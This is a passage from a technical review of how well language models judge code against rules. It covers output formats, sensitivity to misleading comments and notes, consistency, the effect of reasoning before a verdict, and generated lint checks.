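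Programs that read a judge's answers often require JSON, with a schema that lists the fields and their order. Here are two possible answers to the question about `checkperfectsquare`:

```
{"violation": true, "reason": "The name joins three words ..."}

{"reason": "The name joins three words ...", "violation": true}
```

A model writes these answers from left to right. In the first, it must choose `true` or `false` for `violation` before it has written any reasoning, so its explanation comes after the verdict. In the second, it writes its reason before it chooses. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes the same mechanism, and the schemas in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a "thought" field before the "answer" field. The order matters less for a reasoning model if it can reason before it starts the JSON.

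Software can also enforce the format by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break the schema. If the verdict field comes first, the model has to output `true` or `false` there, even if it would otherwise have written "Let me check the name".

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) shows how much a required output format can lower accuracy on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini solved 60% when it could reason freely and 51% when the answer had to be valid JSON. With a long schema in the prompt, it solved 34%. When it had to reply with a function call, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning, and solved 10%. These problems take many steps, so a judge checking a naming rule would probably lose much less accuracy.

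Asking for structured output can reduce accuracy even when the reasoning comes before the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic. The formats shown in the paper have a reasoning field before the answer. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt only requested the format and by 2.3 to 8.7 points when software also enforced it. Three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average from the request alone. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost far more in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), scoring 77% on school mathematics in plain text and 49% in JSON.

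Researchers disagree about whether requesting an output format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite in three open models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The most likely explanation is that the loss from enforcement depends on the model and the format. In *The Format Tax*, GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on mathematics with enforced JSON but lost 59 points with enforced XML, where it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

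Requiring a format can also help. When OLMo 3.1 32B could write freely, it guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without writing any reasoning. Requiring a reasoning field prevented this.

In the safest remedy that Lee and colleagues tested, the model first answers in free text, and a second call puts the answer into the required format. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two. The code-review tool *DeputyDev* (2025) separates the two steps for the same reason. For a yes-or-no judge, one call may be enough if the model writes freely and ends with a fixed-format line containing only the verdict.

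### Answers that a program can't read

Models that answer in free text may never give a verdict in the expected form, as often happened in the SOLID study. Zhao and colleagues asked for a fixed verdict at the end of each answer. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B supplied one in 99% of cases, but Qwen3 4B did so in only 44%, and it often kept writing until it ran out of room. They left the unreadable answers out of the accuracy figures, so Qwen3's scores cover less than half of the items, perhaps the easier ones.

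A judge's score becomes misleading if the scoring program counts unreadable answers as "no violation". Suppose a judge has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and one answer in ten is unreadable whatever the verdict. Its measured recall drops to 81% and its measured false-alarm rate to 9%. Grading a coding agent this way makes it appear to break fewer rules.

Unreadable answers may be more common when a judge finds a violation, because it often quotes the faulty line, and quoted code can break the answer's format. *LatentMD* (2026) tested whether models could write Python containing triple quotation marks inside triple-quoted text. Depending on the test, only 32% to 68% of the outputs from the largest models were valid. JSON was valid every time, but that test nested braces inside braces, so it doesn't show that JSON is equally safe for quoted code. If one in five answers that report a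 violation is unreadable, and no others are, the measured recall of a judge that catches 90% of violations drops to 72%.

It is better to retry unreadable answers and report how many remain. In the first example, the true recall lies between 81%, if all of them are counted as missed, and 91%, if all are counted as caught. A very low score is also a reason to check for answers that were cut short. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B at first scored 27% because its reasoning had hit the length limit.

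Enforcing a schema fixes most invalid outputs, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, while accuracy went from 57% to 56%. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process customers' orders. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, was correct 83.0% of the time with a prompt alone and 81.3% with a schema, a difference that could be due to chance.

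### Notes about the code

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of adding irrelevant notes about the two answers to the prompt, while leaving the answers unchanged. One note described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. Others described the first as a refined revision of a draft, or as longer and more detailed. The table gives the share of correct choices on the pairs of programs, with the correct program placed first and then second.

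| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Average | Qwen3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.0% / 44.3% | 52.6% | 67.5% / 75.4% | 71.5% |
| confident tone | 92.6% / 8.4% | 50.5% | 76.4% / 66.9% | 71.6% |
| refined revision | 86.9% / 16.8% | 51.9% | 76.7% / 65.5% | 71.1% |
| long and detailed | 30.4% / 72.1% | 51.2% | 57.6% / 80.2% | 68.9% |

The notes strongly affected which program the judges chose, but the averages barely changed. Qwen2.5-Coder could already hardly distinguish the programs, so a remark about tone decided most of its choices.

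Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, whose version they don't name, but only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy on programs rose from 80% to 89% when a note described the correct one as refined. This gain isn't evidence of better judgement, because the same note on a faulty program might have led the model to choose it. The largest drop, from 77% to 61%, came when the judge had to pick the correct one of two software tests and a note said that the correct one included "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

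### Consistent but wrong

To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues asked each judge every question twice, with the same prompt and a moderate temperature of 0.6. Without any notes, GPT gave the same verdict both times on 85% of the programs, 93% of the repairs and 70% of the software tests. Qwen2.5-Coder did so on 59%, 66% and 50%. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would match 50% of the time.

Low consistency limits accuracy. When two runs disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If a model gives the same verdict in both runs on a share *c* of the items, its average accuracy across the runs can't exceed (1 + *c*) ÷ 2. For GPT on software tests, the limit is 85%.

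High consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, however. With the note about trivia, GPT's consistency on software tests rose from 70% to 82% while its accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-Coder's consistency on programs rose from 59% to 86% with the note about a confident tone. Simple arithmetic explains most of that rise. If a judge ignores the code and picks the first answer with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability

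*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder picked the first program about 92% of the time. A judge that picked at random at that rate would agree with itself on 85% of the items, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues measured. Similarly, a judge of rare violations that answers "no violation" at random 98% of the time would agree with itself on 96% of the items.

### Changes to the code itself

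Details inside the code can also sway a judge. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one faulty program per problem. They removed all comments and then made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does. Six models used chain-of-thought to judge whether each program solved its problem. The table shows the Python results for four of them. The first number in each cell is recall on the faulty programs and the second is the false-alarm rate. In the rows below the first, both numbers are changes in percentage points.

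| Change to the code | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.1% / 15.3% | 63.5% / 20.3% | 80.7% / 35.8% | 83.5% / 51.0% |
| comment "correct code" | −12.1 / −7.5 | −11.7 / −8.4 | −15.4 / −18.6 | −25.4 / −34.3 |
| comment suggesting an expert author | −2.3 / +0.1 | −3.3 / −1.6 | +0.6 / +1.0 | 0.0 / +2.8 |
| comment suggesting a beginner | +7.9 / +5.1 | +4.3 / +3.7 | +6.1 / +11.0 | +1.4 / −0.5 |
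| comments that misdescribe the task | +19.4 / +24.2 | +13.0 / +10.9 | +4.8 / +15.5 | +9.5 / +24.5 |
| variables renamed to random letters | −7.7 / −2.6 | −11.7 / −4.6 | −11.7 / −8.8 | −1.6 / −1.0 |
| an unused function added | +4.1 / +7.0 | −6.7 / −1.9 | −0.5 / +3.5 | −0.7 / +4.6 |

A two-word comment made all four models more lenient, while misleading comments made them all stricter. The largest effect on GPT-4o was in Java, where misleading comments raised its false-alarm rate from 13.5% to 40.2%. The average effect was nearly the same in all five languages. Larger models were not reliably less affected by comments. For example, misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini.

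As with the notes, recall and the false-alarm rate usually moved together. The comment "correct code" raised Llama's balanced accuracy by about 4 points, because Llama had been rejecting half of the correct programs. Misleading comments made Claude and Llama more likely to reject code and also worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, since their false alarms rose far more than their recall.

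Moon and colleagues found that Gemini judged Python code more leniently when variables had random names of two or more letters, and longer names had a stronger effect. Adding eight unused functions to the code lowered Gemini's recall from 64% to 47% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 11%.

They also tried a prompt that had Gemini write test cases before judging. The effect of misleading comments on recall shrank from 13 points to 3, but the comment "correct code" still lowered the false-alarm rate by 8 points. The new prompt also lowered balanced accuracy on the unchanged programs from about 72% to 67%, so it did more harm than good. When a rule has nothing to do with comments, removing them before giving the code to the judge is simpler and eliminates four of the six changes, although a comment may contain a legitimate reason for an exception.

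All six models are old, so these effect sizes may not hold for current models. Which details count as irrelevant also depends on the rule. Moon and colleagues asked only whether a program worked, but under a rule that names must be descriptive, renaming `total_sum` to `zhVMfD` creates a real violation. Likewise, a comment that misdescribes a function breaks most documentation rules. A team that repeats the experiment with its own rules has to choose changes that the rule being tested doesn't cover.

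### Telling a layout effect from chance

A verdict may differ between two templates because of the layout or just because the model's output is partly random. Running each template at least twice on the same items separates the two. Suppose the judge flags a given item with probability *p* under template A and *q* under template B. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and a run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², so over all items

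disagreement between templates − average disagreement within a template = average of (*p* − *q*)²

The effect of layout is the rate at which layouts A and B disagree, minus the average rate at which repeated runs of each layout disagree. It is zero only if the layout makes no difference to any item. If repeated runs of A disagree on 4% of the items, repeated runs of B on 6%, and A and B on 12%, randomness accounts for 5 of the 12 points and the layout for the other 7. Alloula and colleagues used a related method, in which they ran every prompt five times, took the majority verdict for each item and counted how many majority verdicts changed between prompts. By that measure, irrelevant background information had little effect on their judges.

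The next step is to write several equivalent templates, say ten, with different headings, separators and orders, run them all on the same items, and report the range of recall and of the false-alarm rate. Some of that range will be due to chance. If there are 200 violations and repeated runs of the same template disagree on 4% of them, randomness gives recall a standard deviation of √(0.02 ÷ 200), or 1 percentage point, where 0.02 is half the disagreement rate. Ten templates that work equally well would then differ in recall by about 3 points from worst to best. Running one template ten times measures this chance range directly.

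Reporting only the best template's score exaggerates the judge's accuracy. In this example, if ten templates were equally good, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. A team that wants to use its best template can choose it using half the items and report its score on the other half.

Running ten templates three times each on 1,000 items takes 30,000 calls. Sclar and colleagues reduced the number of calls needed with FormatSpread, which estimates the range of scores across formats without running every format on every item. It tries formats on small batches of items, using half its calls on the formats that look best and half on those that look worst. With GPT-3.5, searching 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

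A team comparing two models as judges should run both on the same set of templates. If one model scores higher with nearly all of them, the choice of layout can't explain its lead.

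## Does reasoning before the verdict make it more accurate?

Because a language model writes its answer from start to finish, reasoning can inform the verdict only if it comes first. Take the rule "Do not use memory after freeing it" and a C function adapted from Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*:

```
static void evict_entry(struct cache *c, int key) {
    struct entry *e = cache_lookup(c, key);
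    if (e == NULL) return;
    cache_remove(c, key);      /* releases e */
    e->refs--;
    if (e->refs > 0) return;
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
    audit_log("evicted %s", e->name);
}
```

The call to `audit_log` breaks the rule, because it reads `e->name` after the program has freed both the name and the entry. The comment is misleading. The judge also sees the code of `cache_remove`, which only takes the key out of an index and frees nothing. Here are three ways to end the prompt:

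| Form | End of the prompt | What the verdict can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Does the code break the rule? Reply YES or NO." | the rule and the code |
| Verdict-first explanation | "Reply YES or NO, then explain your answer." | the rule and the code |
| Chain-of-thought | "List every call that frees memory and every later use of that memory. Then reply YES or NO." | the rule, the code and the list |

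With the first two prompts, the model has to connect the `free` calls to the later read before it writes its first word. With the third, it can write each fact down and refer back to it. But if it writes that `cache_remove` frees `e`, it will base its verdict on that mistake. Asking for an explanation can still change the verdict even when the verdict comes first, as in Jin and Chen's experiments.

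These differences are less clear in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering and so usually reason first even when the prompt asks for one word. In some models, users can switch this reasoning off and compare the same model's verdicts with and without it.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) compares a yes-or-no prompt with three prompts that ask for reasoning. "Zero-shot" means the prompts contained no solved examples. Ten open models judged 593 vulnerabilities from large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, along with the repaired code. The article says the yes-or-no prompt asks about one named weakness, but the printed prompt asks whether the code contains any vulnerability.

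The chain-of-thought prompt set out six steps, starting with the structure of the code and ending with a decision and suggested fixes. The "Think" prompt asked for open analysis followed by an assessment. "Think & Verify" added a confidence score and a second check of each finding. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts and leave out answers without a clear verdict.

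| Prompt | Vulnerable code flagged | Repaired code passed | Unclear answers | Recall, clear answers | False-alarm rate, clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36.7% | 34.0% | – | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.9% | 54.9% | 20% | 56% | 31% |
| Think | 55.5% | 51.6% | 17% | 66% | 37% |
| Think & Verify | 57.9% | 57.7% | 9% | 63% | 36% |

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that Think & Verify improved both kinds of accuracy by more than 20 points, but the 34.0% in the first row is probably a counting error. With the yes-or-no prompt, CodeLlama 34B flagged 3% of the vulnerable code, so one would expect it to pass about 97% of the nearly identical repaired code. The published figure is 47%, about half that. DeepSeek-V2 flagged 94% and passed 2.9%, also about half the expected 6%, and seven other models show the same pattern.

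If the figures for these nine models should be doubled, the yes-or-no prompt had a balanced accuracy of about 50% in the main test, and Think & Verify raised balanced accuracy by about 7 points, or 13 if unclear answers are left out. In a small extra test on ten vulnerabilities from 2025, where the published figures don't show this pattern, the yes-or-no prompt had a balanced accuracy of 48%.

That is still a real improvement for models that could otherwise only guess. But excluding unclear answers, the three reasoning prompts are nearly equal, with balanced accuracies of 63% to 65%. The self-check seems to help mainly by getting the models to reach a verdict more often. Reasoning also made some models much more likely to flag code. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B flagged 0.3% of the vulnerable code with the yes-or-no prompt and between 44% and 55% with the others.

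### Reasoning about code that isn't there

Some wrong verdicts follow from sound reasoning about too little code. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, describe a repaired function that calls `erealloc` to enlarge a buffer. GPT-4o saw only this function and flagged it, reasoning that the call could fail and return a null pointer. But `erealloc` ends the program when it fails instead of returning a null pointer. A person who couldn't see the code of `erealloc` might have raised the same false alarm.

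Li and colleagues therefore added the functions that the judged code calls, along with type definitions and other context. The judged code averaged about 1,600 tokens and the context about 13,200. Thirteen models, seven of them reasoning models, judged 400 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The prompt described the type of weakness to look for.

Without context, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time. With context, the best model was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which was right 67% of the time and had an F1 of 60%. These figures imply a recall of about 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

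The false-alarm rate in real use would probably be higher. When a model flagged repaired code for a reason other than the original flaw, the researchers told it to ignore that finding and look again, up to four times. The prompt also marked the statements related to the flaw, a hint that a judge of new code wouldn't have. However, the scoring was strict about recall, since a flagged vulnerability counted only if the model explained it correctly. The comparison with 50% to 55% changes both the context and the scoring, so it doesn't show how much the context alone helped.

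Li and colleagues examined the repaired functions on which DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, disagreed. R1 raised a false alarm on 21 of them and V3 on 16, so reasoning did not clearly reduce false alarms, but it did change their causes. V3 failed to mention the repair in 6 of its 16 false alarms, and R1 in only 2 of its 21. R1 usually discussed the repair but wrongly judged it insufficient. In six cases, it reached the right answer and then reversed it.

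Longer reasoning brought diminishing gains. OpenAI's o3-mini used about five times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting as at its medium one, but its accuracy rose by less than 5 points. The researchers also made a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below the starting level. Recall dropped because the model called code vulnerable less often.

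### Reasoning models as judges of code

Reasoning models have a much clearer lead when the judge has to decide which of two programs is correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. A strong model wrote the answers, which were programs, repairs or software tests. Each pair had one correct answer and one faulty one, so guessing would score 50%.

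| Judge | Reasoning model? | Programs | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ 32B | yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | no | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2% | 57.9% | 53.3% |

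General-purpose judges, including the three non-reasoning models in the table, were prompted to write their own solution before comparing the two answers. Even with this prompt, those three did only slightly better than guessing on most tasks. Small models trained to reason did better on programs and repairs, but they were also newer, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

Checking code against a rule is harder than choosing between two programs in one respect, because the judge has nothing to compare the code with. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. QwQ 32B rated the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and lower in 7%. Breaking its ties at random would bring its accuracy to about 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together.

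Testing the same model with and without reasoning isolates the effect of reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did this with small Qwen3 models on general judging tasks. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points and took less than twice the computation. Without reasoning, adding solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy only modestly and took more than eight times the computation.

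Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of paired answers. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and programming. It helped little on questions of knowledge and safety, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. The larger models, which already judged better without reasoning, also gained less from it.

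The newest evidence concerns a rule about physics. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 programs that simulate processes such as heat flow and made a broken copy of each, for example by reversing a sign. The broken copies still ran but gave physically impossible results. With its reasoning set to high, Gemini 3.7 Flash distinguished valid from broken programs with 93% accuracy just by reading them. Letting it run the code added only 1.9 percentage points.

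Berman and colleagues replaced the comments with ones from a different kind of simulation. Gemini 3.7 Flash was largely unaffected, but the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A model can give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a C function in which a call to `strncpy` reads past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but it attributed the vulnerability to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who relied on this explanation to repair the code would leave the flaw in place.

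To find out how common this is, Lu and colleagues had ten models judge 114 vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. Each model judged the code once with a general question and once with a prompt that named the type of weakness. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with a reference based on the repair and the developers' discussions. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a cause that didn't match the reference. The share was 34.6% with the general question and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness.

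GPT-5's mistakes barely change this result. People checked a sample and found that GPT-5 had misjudged 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If the same rates hold among the correct verdicts, the true share is about 29%. A matching cause doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because GPT-5 compared only the conclusion, not each step that led to it.

The share may be specific to weak judges. The ten models' verdicts were right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, so many of the correct ones may have been lucky. More accurate judges may be right by luck less often. In the physics test, when Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified a broken program, 21% of its explanations contained false statements about the code and 31% missed every defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one of the altered lines, and only 3% to 5% of its explanations contained a false statement.

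Lu and colleagues sorted the models' faulty explanations into 12 kinds of error and found that most came from misreading the code or from poor logic. For example, a model might notice an unsafe operation but overlook the check that made it safe. Models seldom invented code that wasn't there. One misreading often led to further errors, because later steps in the reasoning relied on it.

Models also reasoned correctly less often when the researchers altered 100 short test programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables and adding unused code. The F1 for reasoning, which counts a detected flaw only if the stated cause is right, fell by an average of 26.7 points when the prompt asked the general question and 14.5 points when it named the weakness. On the unaltered programs, naming the weakness raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 69% to 96%. Stating the rule precisely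 may therefore improve a model's reasoning as much as telling it to reason.

### Reasoning that a program can check

Free-form reasoning is hard to check automatically because a false step may sit among many true ones. Hu and colleagues found such problems even in recent models. They gave four models 64 functions that use memory after freeing it, along with repaired versions, and asked for chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-5.5 judged 60% of all the functions correctly and wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired ones, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones. It named the right type of flaw in only 16% of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 38% of the repaired functions, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 46%.

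In 44% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge from memory, such as a published vulnerability, and 61% of these claims were wrong.

Their tool, VERA, has the model write its reasoning as a structured record instead of prose. For rules about memory, each piece of memory is in one of three states: not yet allocated, allocated or freed. The model lists the relevant variables and operations, then records how each operation changes the state along each path through the function. Using freed memory is a violation. The record also includes the verdict. The table shows a faulty record for `evict_entry`.

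| Operation | Model's record | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` | `e` is allocated | `e` is allocated |
| `cache_remove` | `e` is freed | frees nothing |
| `e->refs--` | use after freeing: violation | permitted use |
| `free(e->name)`, `free(e)` | missing | frees the name and the entry |
| `audit_log` | missing | use after freeing: the real violation |

The verdict, YES, is right, but the model relied on the outdated comment and pointed to the wrong line. VERA can detect this without being given the correct verdict. One check compares the listed operations with the code and detects the missing calls to `free`. Another finds that nothing in `cache_remove` justifies changing the state of `e` to freed. VERA has eight checks, six of which rely mainly on ordinary programs. A language model handles the other two, which look for unsupported assumptions and for different names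 that refer to the same memory.

Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records. The checks for invalid changes of state and for verdicts that contradict the record caught every inserted error. The program that looks for missing or invented variables and operations caught 53% to 68%. With GPT-4.1, the check for unsupported assumptions caught only 20% to 47%, so a false assumption about code outside the function may go undetected.

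Hu and colleagues then applied VERA to records from six models on five types of flaw. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, the verdict didn't fit the rest of the record in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the incorrect ones. They conclude that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that reasoning is irrelevant to the verdict. VERA can mark a record as faulty for leaving out an operation that had no bearing on the answer. Filling in a record may also cause mistakes that the model wouldn't make in prose. The claim that a model judge misses 87% of the errors VERA detects needs similar caution, because the judge was given free-form explanations while VERA checked structured records, and an error in one need not appear in the other.

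The records show more clearly how missing code leads to false alarms. One rule required a program to release resources such as open files. The models flagged 75% of the functions that broke this rule and 73% of those that followed it, so their verdicts were little better than guesses. The release often happens in code outside the excerpt, and the models tended to assume that it never happened. Reasoning alone cannot settle such a case, but a model allowed to answer "undetermined" could say so.

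VERA makes a verdict easier to audit, but Hu and colleagues don't test whether writing the record makes the verdict more accurate. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as a graph, in which each step names the earlier steps it depends on. When the prompt named the weakness, the model scored 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1%. The small model had special training on similar vulnerabilities, so its higher score can't be attributed to the graph format alone.

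### When reasoning is worth its cost

Reasoning is most useful when the verdict depends on several linked facts. In `evict_entry`, the judge has to find where the program frees the memory, follow the same path onwards and notice the later use. Checking a rule against fetching every column of a database table doesn't require linking facts this way, because the offending query is usually visible in one place. When Zhang and colleagues read individual judgments, they similarly found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps and changed little when the answer was obvious. It did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

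When a judge checks many rules, it may be worth using reasoning only where it helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a program that decides for each item whether the judge should reason, while keeping the average number of tokens under a set limit. A simpler method for code rules would be to test the judge with and without reasoning on labelled examples of each rule, then use reasoning only for the rules where it reduces errors.

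Several apparent conflicts between studies arise because some put the verdict before the reasoning and others put it after. Mahmud's instruction to trace the logic of chip designs didn't help, but the verdict still came first, so this isn't evidence against reasoning before the verdict.

Other results conflict because the tasks differed or the prompts asked for different kinds of reasoning. Reasoning prompts didn't consistently help the models Isberg tested find SQL antipatterns, many of which are visible in a single statement. The SOLID prompt that began with general signs of bad design did badly, perhaps because it drew the model's attention away from the SOLID principles. A prompt that makes the judge collect evidence about whether the code breaks the stated rule is a better test of whether reasoning helps.

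The amount of code shown and the scoring method explain much of the remaining difference. In the study by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 missed many violations but raised few false alarms, while the newer models that Hu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 38% to 74% of the repaired functions. R1 saw much more of the surrounding program than those models did, and its scoring did not count false alarms about other flaws. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 93% comes from textbook programs with planted defects, where the model could see nearly all the evidence.

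Hinrichs and colleagues tested step-by-step prompts on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so their results are poor evidence about newer models that reason by default. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt may change little for the newer models, and comparing their reasoning settings is more useful.

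## What makes the verdicts dependable enough to use?

No prompt removes all of a model's errors, so a team that wants to rely on its verdicts has to limit what it decides. The model can write a check once, which an ordinary program then runs to produce every later verdict. It can sort the warnings from an analyser that has already flagged suspicious code. Or it can judge alone, with a filter that hides any verdict below a certain confidence.

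### The model writes the check

The simplest check is a setting in an existing linter. *Still Manual?* presents LintCFG, which has GPT-4o turn a style guide into linter settings in five steps. The model first rewrites each rule in a small formal notation, so the rule that certain documentation tags need a description becomes "Mandatory: No [EmptyDescription] for [@param, @return, @throws, @deprecated]". It then picks the linter settings that seem to match, chooses their options, discards any that don't fit the rule, and writes the configuration file.

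For Google's Java guide and the linter Checkstyle, LintCFG chose the right settings and option values for 72% of the 68 rules. GPT-4o, given Checkstyle's documentation in a single prompt, did so for 38%, and only 19% of the settings it proposed were right. For Google's JavaScript guide and the linter ESLint, LintCFG was right on 71% of 149 rules. That is only 11 percentage points better than a program that always answered "no setting", because ESLint has no setting for 60% of these rules.

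A wrong linter setting gives the same wrong verdict on every file until somebody notices. In a user study with 14 developers, one chose Checkstyle's `EmptyBlock` for Google's rule on empty blocks because of its name, but that setting reports empty blocks, while the rule concerns only where their braces go. Developers who saw LintCFG's suggestions configured 95% of the rules correctly, compared with 24% for those who didn't. But the suggestions seem to have been right for all six rules in the study, so the study doesn't show whether developers would catch a wrong one.

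Where no setting exists, the model can write a new check. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues tested this in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) with LINTBENCH, a set of 113 rules from Android Lint, the standard checker for Android apps. One rule warns against giving the random-number generator `SecureRandom` a fixed seed, which makes its output predictable. A working check has to find calls to `setSeed`, confirm that they belong to `SecureRandom`, and work out whether the seed is a constant. The model wrote each check from the rule's description. The check then had to compile and pass the original developers' tests, whose code the model never saw.

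| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts | Up to four corrections | Corrections and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 65% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 48% | 66% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13% | 49% | 50% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 14% | 37% | 50% | 57% |

In the last two columns, the model could revise its check after receiving the compiler's errors and the messages from failed tests. This helped partly because many early attempts called functions that Android Lint doesn't have, and a compiler detects such calls at once.

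Faulty logic was harder to correct. Of the checks that compiled but failed their tests, 87% missed violations. All 16 of Gemini's remaining failures were of this kind, and five further attempts fixed none of them. Such errors are easy to overlook in use, because a check that never reports anything gives the same result as a working check on code that always complies.

The 85% also depends on having tests. A team with a new rule would have to write them first, to give the model feedback and to choose which attempt to keep. LINTBENCH has only 2.6 tests per rule on average, and they mostly don't count extra warnings on code that already contains a violation, so some false alarms were missed.

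The description has to be complete too. Fakorede and colleagues had removed 35 other rules, 22 of them because the description left out something the tests required. For instance, the description of one rule on naming analytics events only referred to an outside document. With corrections and documentation, the models passed only 12% of the attempts on these 35 rules.

Security checks are even harder to write. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the fix for a known vulnerability and asked them to write a check that would find the same mistake. The agents succeeded on an average of 32% of the 300 tasks, and the best combination of model and agent software reached 45%. About 74% of the checks distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one as expected, but many of those failed other requirements, such as capturing the general mistake rather than recognising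 one piece of code.

Once a generated check works, its verdicts no longer depend on prompt layout or model updates. A team can run it over all its existing code, read the warnings, correct the check and run the tests again. In LINTBENCH, each successful check cost between 12 and 35 cents to generate, while a language model judge costs money every time it reads a piece of code.

Some rules don't fit this design. One of Google's Java rules restricts which classes a file may import in a certain way, and enforcing it requires looking into other files. Checkstyle can't do that, but a more powerful program could. For a rule that comments must explain a function's purpose, a program can confirm only that a comment exists, but it can still pass the functions that have comments on to a judge.

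### The model sorts an analyser's warnings

Security teams already use programs this way. An analyser such as CodeQL traces how data moves through a program and reports every path on which a user's input might reach a risky operation. Many of these reports are false alarms. In one test program, a list contains the fixed text "safe", a user's input and the fixed text "moresafe", in that order. The program removes the first item and uses the second of the remaining two, which is always "moresafe". CodeQL reports a possible SQL injection because it doesn't determine which item the program takes from the list.

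In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) had ten models sort such warnings. For each warning, their tool inserts the code along the reported path into a template with a checklist for that type of weakness. The checklist covers risky patterns, safe patterns, and operations that people often mistake for protection. The model replies in JSON, and the tool drops the warnings that the model labels false.

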